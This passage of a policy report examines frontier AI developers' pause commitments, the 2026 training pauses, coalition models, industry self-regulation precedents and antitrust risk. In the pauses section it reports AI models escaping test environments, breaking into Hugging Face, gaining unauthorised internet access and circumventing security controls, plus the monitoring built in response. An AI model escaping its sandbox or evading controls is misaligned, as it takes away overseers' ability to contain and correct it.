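Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer promised that Anthropic would meet the higher standards alone. Anthropic said its tests had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high either. This ambiguity made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that the strictest standards might be impossible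 for one company to meet. The research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

These reasons explain why Anthropic expected to miss its own standards, but not why it should keep training if it did. A company that can't protect a model can still keep its promise by not building it. The case for dropping the promise therefore depends on the replacement argument, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) makes in its introduction. If one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument is only as strong as the evidence about particular rivals, and the policy acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen".

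### What Anthropic promises now

The latest version is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix sets out three commitments that depend on competitors. The last column of the table adds how the number of rivals affects each condition.

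| Condition | What Anthropic promises | Effect of more rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead | Harder to meet |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs | Harder to meet |
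| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay | Easier to meet |

The first two commitments don't cover the case that worries people most, in which at least one close rival is careless. Suppose each rival has a 50 percent chance of being close, and each close rival has a 60 percent chance of being demonstrably careful. With one rival, Anthropic is clearly ahead 50 percent of the time and has a careful close rival another 30 percent, so one of the two commitments applies 80 percent of the time. This falls to 64 percent with two rivals and 13 percent with nine. The third commitment is more likely to apply when there are more rivals, because nine are more likely than one to invent a safeguard worth copying, but it doesn't require any delay.

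Anthropic decides for itself whether the conditions hold, and it says it will often lack the information to be sure. It has also changed its definition of "highly capable". In February, the term meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. By July, the threshold was met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of progress had doubled or was about to, plausibly because of automated research. The July version adds that the threshold isn't met if AI's help only offsets a slowdown from other causes.

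The main objection to the February change is that it makes every promise of this kind less believable. Other developers gain from a promise only if they expect its author to keep it when doing so becomes hard. Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise before reaching the levels at which it expected the promise to be hardest to keep. Rivals might reasonably expect it to give up the new commitments too, which its board can change after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If a company known for caution revises its promises under competitive pressure, rivals may trust other companies' promises even less.

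Anthropic's defence is that it could have kept the old promise in name by defining the higher standards so that they were easy to meet. Admitting the problem openly was more honest. A conditional commitment can also be more credible than an unconditional one, since the company has less reason to break it when its rivals are holding back too. But this is only true if rivals can check the condition and have a realistic chance of meeting it. Checking and meeting it are both harder with ten developers, especially when the company making the promise also judges the evidence.

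Since April, the policy has also made clear that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances, and the current version says the company "would strongly consider" doing so. This is a statement of intent, so Anthropic is free to pause alone but not obliged to.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind refer to rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the opposite default. It requires OpenAI to maintain certain safeguards, but OpenAI may relax them if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

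A single careless rival can therefore make this exception available, whereas Anthropic's second commitment depends on every close rival being careful. If each rival has a 10 percent chance of such a release, the chance of at least one is 10 percent with one rival and 61 percent with nine. The last of OpenAI's tests may also become easier to pass when there are many developers, because the risk one company adds looks small beside a large existing risk. But a second dangerous system usually adds to the risk from the first, as in the earlier examples.

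The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer. It says that some safeguards benefit society much less unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that Google's adoption may depend on whether others do the same. It doesn't say how many others would be enough. If every developer adopted a clause like this and waited for the rest, none would have to adopt the safeguards first.

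Even a promise that doesn't mention rivals depends on someone deciding that its condition has been met. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed OpenAI's "critical" threshold, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed that the threshold was crossed.

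### What companies and staff said about acting alone

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, discusses AI systems that could design their own successors. It argues that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that one company could pause alone immediately but that this "accomplishes much less". A lone pause would change which company led without starting the wider deliberation that the essay calls for.

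That claim is narrower than saying a lone pause achieves nothing, and it is true only if the pause lasts longer than the leader's lead. Otherwise, the front-runner doesn't change. Anthropic also says it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. The word "expect" makes this a statement of intent rather than a conditional commitment.

A joint pause would be hard to arrange. Anthropic wants several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others have stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead.

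OpenAI took a different position the day before, saying that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI innovation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. This argument applies to a joint pause arranged by companies as well as to one company acting alone.

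Staff at several companies then signed a statement expressing a similar view. "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, had 1,224 signatories in the version that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories say that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI progress. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but they don't ask any company to slow down now.

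Nearly all the signatories worked for four companies. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list saved on the day of publication, includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, together 98 percent of the 1,134 names. Senior staff signed, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. The statement is good evidence that people at the leading American companies feel this pressure, but weaker evidence that one company's restraint would fail, because signatories who want a common rule have a reason to emphasise the difficulty of acting alone.

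Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* presents the statement as proof that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. It also reports that OpenAI had already paused some of its training because of the Hugging Face break-in.

### Four pauses in five months

What followed involved two kinds of training. In pretraining, usually an early and expensive stage, a model learns from an enormous amount of data. In reinforcement learning, it then learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

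| Developer and date | What stopped | Length | Trigger | What rivals did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in | Anthropic disclosed a pause about two weeks later |
| Anthropic, reported 2 September | Reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents involving its own models | OpenAI halted again, after a new incident |
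| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model gained unauthorised internet access | Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October; Anthropic delayed pretraining in November |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei | OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide limits |

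When OpenAI first paused training, it also shifted resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It also introduced monitoring that alerts its security teams within 30 minutes of worrying activity and automatically pauses the work if they can't resolve the alert in that time.

Anthropic's first pause followed two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes a response much like OpenAI's. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. Both companies brought in METR, an independent evaluation group, and identified their reinforcement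 learning environments as part of the problem.

OpenAI's safeguards did not prevent another incident. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model circumvented security controls and reached the internet in September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access. The first pause may still have prevented other incidents, but its two weeks of repairs evidently left a serious gap.

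The November delay has the widest scope, because it holds up the next generation of models instead of one stage of work on existing ones. Amodei said Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security before training that generation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the company could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which would be a broader step, but Amodei mentions only pretraining in the passage describing the delay.

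Government action caused some other delays in 2026. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and government officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The companies had little choice, so these delays don't show how much caution a developer would choose for itself.

### Did the companies follow each other?

OpenAI paused first, then Anthropic, then OpenAI again, and finally Anthropic for longer. This order looks like reciprocity, and some people in the industry credited the July statement with the first two pauses. But both companies had just had incidents of their own, and a company whose model has escaped a test has good reason to stop and repair the test whatever its rivals do.

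Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that developers copy each other's pauses and that they don't. If a developer with an incident of its own would pause 60 percent of the time without copying and 80 percent with it, seeing that developer pause should raise the observer's belief in copying only from 50 to 57 percent. If a developer without an incident would pause 5 percent of the time without copying and 30 percent with it, seeing that developer pause should raise the belief from 50 to 86 percent.

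Only the November delay could provide evidence of the stronger kind, and it came more than a month after OpenAI had resumed training. Anthropic was also under other pressures, which could explain the delay without any influence from OpenAI. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that the company was not a safe AI laboratory. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with Anthropic.

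The timing of the first two pauses doesn't settle the matter either. If Anthropic's pause lasted at least three weeks and had ended by 2 September, it began by 12 August, before OpenAI's formal announcement. Anthropic could still have known that OpenAI had stopped, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to have mentioned it publicly around the time of the July statement. Whatever the cause, the two pauses probably overlapped, and during the overlap neither company would have lost much ground to the other, although Google and Meta were free to continue.

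There is better evidence that developers copy safeguards and policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks soon after Anthropic did, and the monitoring systems of August were very similar. Amodei says this happens partly through hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this effect is real but objects that Anthropic's position at the front also encourages others to race. As Amodei accepts, a company can set an example from second place, so influence is a weaker reason to stay in front.

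OpenAI responded to the November delay the same day, when Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence and for shared safety standards. Their proposal may eventually lead to a common rule, but it doesn't lower OpenAI's hazard in the meantime. After the first two pauses, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, but each company still made its own decision about the later ones.

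### What the delays cost

A developer must lose a lot by pausing for the pause to be strong evidence that it is willing to make sacrifices, and the visible losses so far are modest. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the November announcement. Investors apparently didn't expect the delay to do lasting damage, and some may have valued the company's reputation for caution. But rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, so the price may have risen for other reasons. One morning's trading is also a poor guide to the outcome of a race that could last years.

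Anthropic could be losing less than six weeks of progress. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its chips for the later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that such a public fake pause would probably prompt a whistleblower to come forward. Both could be right, since a company can time a real pause for the point in its training cycle when it loses the least by waiting.

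The transfer of staff may be the larger sacrifice, because those employees will still be away from model development after pretraining resumes. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related work indefinitely, and it was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

Anthropic's new waiting period gives a rough idea of how much less a company will do alone than it recommends for everyone. Amodei proposed a rule that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days by itself, roughly a sixth to a quarter as long. The trial is a first step, so the company might accept a longer wait, but the theory of racing does predict that a developer will wait less time alone than it recommends for everyone.

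### Six weeks against the lead

Whether six weeks is a long delay depends on which rival is catching up. Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly level on Epoch AI's index in November, so Anthropic had no clear lead to lose. If the full delay carries over to the release date and OpenAI doesn't wait, Anthropic will be about six weeks behind where it would have been, or between one and three points on the index at the rates of progress discussed earlier. Six weeks is at least half of Google's lag in October and a little under half of Moonshot's in early December.

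Neither company seems to have lost its position because of the earlier pauses. If every paused day had delayed the next model by a day, OpenAI's two halts between August and October would have set it back 25 days. Yet its best model was level with Anthropic's in October, after both companies had paused, and the two were still tied at the top of the index in November. Either the pauses delayed both companies about equally, or much of the work continued during them.

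The benefit of the November delay depends on what Anthropic does with the time. Six weeks of safety research would lower the next model's hazard by about 3 percent at the earlier example's rate of 2 percent a month, and by about 11 percent at Gan's rate of 8 percent. Better protection for the weights should outlast the delay, but theft is largely a weakest-link problem, so the protection will do less good if OpenAI or Google guards an equally capable model less carefully.

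## Industry agreements and the number of firms

Each of the four pauses in 2026 was one company's decision, and no rival had promised to join. A voluntary industry code can make one company's restraint worth more, because the other members may abandon the code if that company leaves. In that case, the company's restraint reduces the hazard from its own work and also keeps the other members restrained.

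### Why three firms hold back and a fourth does not

Suppose that each firm that holds back gives every firm in the industry, itself included, a benefit b of 1, at a cost c to itself of 2.5. A firm that held back alone would lose 2.5 and gain 1. If two firms held back together, each would lose 2.5 and gain 2, which still isn't worthwhile. If three firms did, each would lose 2.5 and gain 3, for a net gain of 0.5.

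If one of the three left, the other two would no longer gain from holding back, so they would stop too. The firm that left would then get 0 instead of 0.5. A fourth firm has no reason to join, because it already gets 3 without holding back and would get only 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 as a member. Three firms therefore form a stable coalition, which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In this model, the size of the stable coalition is c/b, rounded up.

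| Firms in the industry | Firms that hold back | Net gain per member | Net gain per outsider | Industry's total gain | Total if all held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 (100%) | 0.5 | – | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3 (60%) | 0.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 3 (30%) | 0.5 | 3 | 22.5 | 75 |

Each member is decisive in every row. If holding back cuts a firm's hazard by 0.005, one departure adds 0.015 to the total, because the other two members also stop holding back. Leakage is −200 percent whether the industry has three firms or ten. Three restrained firms achieve the full effect of a common rule in an industry of three, but only 30 percent of it in an industry of ten.

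Having more firms also makes the coalition harder to form. Ten firms can form 120 different groups of three, and every firm would rather be one of the seven outsiders, who gain six times as much as the members. The example also assumes that outsiders don't expand. If they undid 40 percent of each member's cutback, each of the three members would give up 2.5 for a benefit of only 1.8, and restraint would be worthwhile only with at least five members.

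An agreement could try to include every firm by taking effect only if all ten sign. Each firm would then gain 7.5 by signing and nothing by refusing, provided it believed the others would not go ahead without it. But once nine have signed, they would each gain 6.5 by going ahead without the tenth, so the tenth can refuse and expect them to continue.

### Treaties and industry targets

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, analysed the same problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Countries have no government above them, so a treaty has to be in each member's own interest. Barrett found that a treaty can keep many members only when they would gain little by cooperating. When the potential gain is large, a stable treaty may have only two or three members.

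The example shows the same pattern if newcomers take a share of a fixed benefit. Suppose each restrained firm still gives up 2.5 units but creates 3 units of benefit for the whole industry to divide. With three firms, nothing changes. With ten, each firm gets only 0.3 from each restrained firm, so restraint is worthwhile for members only if at least nine firms join. With nine members, each member gains 0.2, and the industry gains 4.5 instead of 22.5. Society would prefer nine restrained firms to three, but the agreement would fail if two firms refused to join.

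Treaties can do better if countries lose something by staying out. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that hadn't joined. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and Barrett later argued that the trade restrictions were an important reason.

A government can impose the penalty on an industry. Dawson and Segerson (2008), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled a regulator that sets an industry-wide target and threatens a tax if the industry misses it. They found that a group of firms may meet the target even though others free-ride, because the participants still do better than they would under the tax.

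For example, a regulator might ask ten firms for 60 units of safety work in total and threaten a rule that would cost each firm 55 if they fall short. Assume that doing g units costs a firm g²/2. Six firms could meet the target by doing 10 units each, at a cost of 50 per firm, which is less than the rule would cost them. Five firms would have to do 12 units each, at a cost of 72, so they would accept the rule instead. Six firms therefore do the work, because the target would be missed if any of them dropped out, and the other four do nothing. The work costs 300 in total, compared with 180 if all ten shared it equally.

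With three firms and a target of 18, two would take part. Participation falls from 67 percent with three firms to 60 percent with ten, much less than it falls in the coalition without a regulator. A credible threat can offset most of the disadvantage of having more firms, at least when the regulator adjusts the target to the size of the industry.

### The chemical industry's code

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, worker safety and emergency planning that all its members had to adopt.

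King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They used government data on toxic emissions from about 3,600 chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996, and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Members started out dirtier than non-members and improved more slowly once the programme was running. In those years, the association didn't expel members for ignoring the codes. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

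A code without penalties can attract the firms that most need a better image. Lenox and Nash (2003), in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, compared four trade association programmes and found that chemical firms that polluted more were more likely to join Responsible Care. In the pulp and paper industry, cleaner firms were more likely to join the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, which could expel members that didn't comply. Lenox and Nash suggest that the threat of expulsion kept poor performers away.

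Later evidence on Responsible Care is more mixed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, estimated that the programme raised members' toxicity-weighted emissions by about 16 percent relative to similar plants. But in a companion study, they estimated that it cut members' industrial accidents by roughly two-thirds. The results may differ because an accident makes the news and hurts every chemical company, while most people never hear about a plant's routine emissions. If so, an AI code might do more to prevent embarrassing incidents than to reduce dangers that outsiders can't see.

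Barnett and King (2008) studied this shared reputation in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*. They found that an accident at one chemical company also lowered its competitors' share prices, especially those of the companies most similar to it. These drops became smaller after Responsible Care began.

That benefited the industry, but not necessarily society. If investors stop blaming a company for its competitors' accidents, the company has less reason to make those competitors operate safely. Together, King and Lenox's results and Barnett and King's finding suggest that a code can protect an industry's reputation without making its members cleaner. An AI code could likewise reduce the backlash from an accident without making accidents less likely.

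### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The American nuclear industry did much better. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, its utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all roughly 55 companies with nuclear plants joined. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of the institute by the political scientist Joseph Rees, takes its title from the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end nuclear power for all of them.

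INPO sent teams that included experienced staff from other utilities to inspect each plant, and gave the plant a confidential rating. Chief executives learned one another's ratings at a yearly meeting, so the head of a badly run utility had to meet peers who knew how poorly it had been rated. Emergency shutdowns, a common measure of how well a reactor is run, fell from more than seven per reactor in 1980 to about one a year in the early 1990s. Government regulation also became stricter after the accident, so the decline was not due to INPO alone.

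Peer pressure had limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner, Philadelphia Electric, to fix the problems. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board for a change of leadership, and the company's leaders left the following year. Rees argues that INPO depended on the commission's power to shut a plant, which INPO itself lacked.

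The utilities also shared the financial cost of an accident. Under a federal law, if the damage exceeds the responsible plant's insurance, the owner of every other large reactor has to contribute, up to $63 million per reactor from 1988. Because the payment is set per reactor, another utility's accident cost an operator as much in an industry of 55 companies as it would have in one of ten, whereas an operator's share of a fixed loss would shrink as the industry grew.

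The nuclear case is less encouraging for AI because American utilities in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs didn't lose its customers to another nuclear operator, and it could share what it had learned without helping a competitor. INPO therefore solved a free-rider problem in an industry with almost no race. Chemical companies did compete with one another, although not for a single prize.

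These cases can't show how much the number of firms matters by itself. The nuclear industry had fewer firms than the chemical industry, but it also had complete membership, regular inspections, shared liability, a strong regulator and little competition. Any of these could explain its success. Still, the nuclear industry had 55 companies, more than five times the highest count of frontier AI developers in this report, so having ten developers doesn't by itself rule out self-regulation. The forestry programme also suggests that expulsion can matter in an industry with many firms. Having few firms probably helps most by making it easier to get them all to join.

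### The agreements among AI developers

The Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and the list later grew to 20. Each company promised to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them.

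The companies also have a standing organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum runs a fund for independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information. Felstead notes that very little is public about how the sharing works.

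The newest agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Its signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The table shows how many of the ten developers within about six months of the frontier take part in each scheme.

| Scheme | Participants | Of the ten frontier developers | Penalties | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023–24 | 16 | 5 | None | None |
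| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 | 6 | None | Only if a company exceeds its own risk thresholds |
| Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 5 | None announced | None |
| White House Accord, 2026 | 6 | 4 | None | None |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google belong to all four schemes, so the schemes cover the whole frontier if it consists of only those three. The wider count is the relevant one for dangers that begin at a fixed level of ability, and on that count the schemes leave out around half of the developers. Of the five Chinese developers, only Z.ai belongs to any of the schemes. It signed only the Seoul commitments, under its earlier name, Zhipu AI.

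The accord calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that it doesn't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
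4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and oversees repairs.

Like the chemical and nuclear codes, the accord followed accidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside a test. The outside auditor is an improvement on the early years of Responsible Care, when companies largely assessed themselves. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, whereas INPO shared its ratings with the heads of rival companies. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could also compare audit results at those meetings, although the accord doesn't require this.

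The accord is also backed by only a vague threat of legislation. It says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but Trump, who has resisted new AI safety rules, called it "morally binding" and told companies to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the companies with accepting responsibility for safety. In Dawson and Segerson's model, firms meet the target because they expect something worse if they miss it, so such a weak threat gives AI companies little reason to do anything expensive.

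Nvidia may be the most useful signatory for enforcement. It supplies chips to most of the industry and could refuse to sell them to a developer that failed its audits, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined. The accord doesn't give Nvidia this role, and Nvidia would lose sales if it took it on.

The four layers could still lower risk by making developers more careful at whatever speed they choose. In Gan's model, raising every developer's safety spending from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 percent. A common rule on speed would cut it much further. The accord doesn't require any company to increase its safety spending by that much.

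### Why an agreement to pause may be illegal

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, named in the lawsuit as SpaceXAI.

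The plaintiffs argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that subscribers therefore get less for their money. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, reports that they object only to the agreement, not to a company slowing down by itself. If they are right, a company can legally slow down alone, which is the form of restraint that rivals can most easily undo, but it can't legally prevent this by agreeing with those rivals to slow down together.

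Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those that simply fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their purpose, and a joint pause in training looks much like a limit on output. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

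A safety motive may not make an agreement between competitors legal. In 1978, a professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the US Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The court ruled that the society couldn't justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. AI companies that justified a pause by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

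Companies may lawfully copy one another's decisions if they haven't agreed to do so. This means OpenAI and Anthropic could both lawfully pause after incidents of their own. But a company that says it will pause if its rivals do is making something close to an offer, and a rival that publicly agrees may appear to accept it. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint treats Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and uses no leaked documents. Conditional commitments that might help developers trust one another could therefore also be used as evidence against them.

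Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs use this to argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. But each company remained free to set its own speed, since public support for a slower pace is not a binding agreement.

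Other kinds of cooperation are less risky. Felstead's list includes testing one another's models, reporting incidents, sharing safety methods, setting technical standards and agreeing to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. Testing and reporting don't require anyone to produce less, although companies could still face legal trouble if they exchanged prices or product plans in the process. A joint pause is the exception, because its purpose is to make companies produce less for a while.

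Legal risk can break up a small coalition. The plaintiffs want damages of three times what subscribers lost. In the first example in this section, suppose that the chance of losing such a case adds 0.6 to the cost of taking part. The cost rises from 2.5 to 3.1, so three firms would no longer gain by holding back. This ends the agreement if the field has only three firms, but in a field of ten, four firms could still gain by holding back together.

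An agreement to slow development is also more likely to attract an antitrust lawsuit when there are few developers. If two or three companies control the whole frontier, they can slow it down without worrying much about outsiders, which makes their agreement more effective for safety and more harmful to competition. With ten companies, an agreement would need to include more of them to have the same effect, and an agreement among three would leave customers with seven other developers to choose from.

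### Proposed ways around the problem

The most direct solution is for Congress to exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill. But Congress had not enacted an exemption when the plaintiffs sued in September, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

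Critics suspect that the companies want protection from competition as much as from catastrophe. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". The Trump administration called the companies' bid for a broad exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360 (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson also questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

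The suspicion is reasonable, since a joint slowdown would let companies spend less on training while charging the same prices. But the same agreement could also lower risk, so a profit motive doesn't prove that the danger is invented, and the plaintiffs in the lawsuit don't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. The practical question is whether an exemption can cover safety measures without also covering agreements about prices, customers or the exclusion of newcomers.

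Most of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted in November preferred official guidance to an antitrust exemption. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes them anonymously. One said that industries had long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought that regulators were neither allowed nor qualified to trade off competition against safety, and warned that people would soon demand the same treatment for other social goals. Several suggested that companies describe their plans to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue.

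Such a letter would reassure companies about government action, but it wouldn't stop lawsuits from customers or other private plaintiffs, and private plaintiffs filed the September lawsuit. Felstead proposes new laws modelled on existing ones for joint research and information sharing. One existing law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, lets registered research ventures pay only actual damages instead of triple. If a similar law cut the legal cost in the coalition example from 0.6 to 0.2, three firms would again gain slightly by holding back.

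Some cooperation may need no new law. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can legally do more joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. One of the Chamber's experts recommended a standards organisation. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) considers having developers hire the same auditor, which would tell the others to pause when one company's model failed a safety test. An auditor could limit how much competitors learn about one another, but a court might still find that the companies had an agreement if they had all promised in advance to obey the auditor.

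A government rule avoids the problem because the companies don't have to agree on anything. It would also reach developers that would never sign a voluntary code, although an American rule can't bind a laboratory in China. The companies may lawfully ask for such a rule together, and the plaintiffs in the September lawsuit say they don't object to that. Trump rejected calls for regulation that month, so a developer that wants its rivals to slow down still has to persuade them without appearing to make a deal.

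## Would fewer developers make caution more rational?

A merger would avoid this problem, since two laboratories with the same owner can slow down together without making a deal. Some people therefore want fewer frontier developers, or even just one. Their case has four premises:

1. With fewer developers, each counts more of the harm from a catastrophe as its own.
2. Each is under less pressure to race.
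3. They can agree on restraint more easily.
4. Mergers can reduce the number without attracting newcomers who raise it again.

Each premise can fail separately. The argument also assumes that the remaining developers are at least as careful as the ones that disappear.

### How much harm a merged company counts

Suppose a catastrophe would wipe out 100 units of AI companies' future profit and do 9,900 units of harm to everyone else. If three equal companies each count only their own losses, each counts about 33 units, or a third of one percent of the total harm. If all three merge, the new company counts 100 units, or one percent. The merger triples the harm a company counts, but 99 percent still falls on other people.

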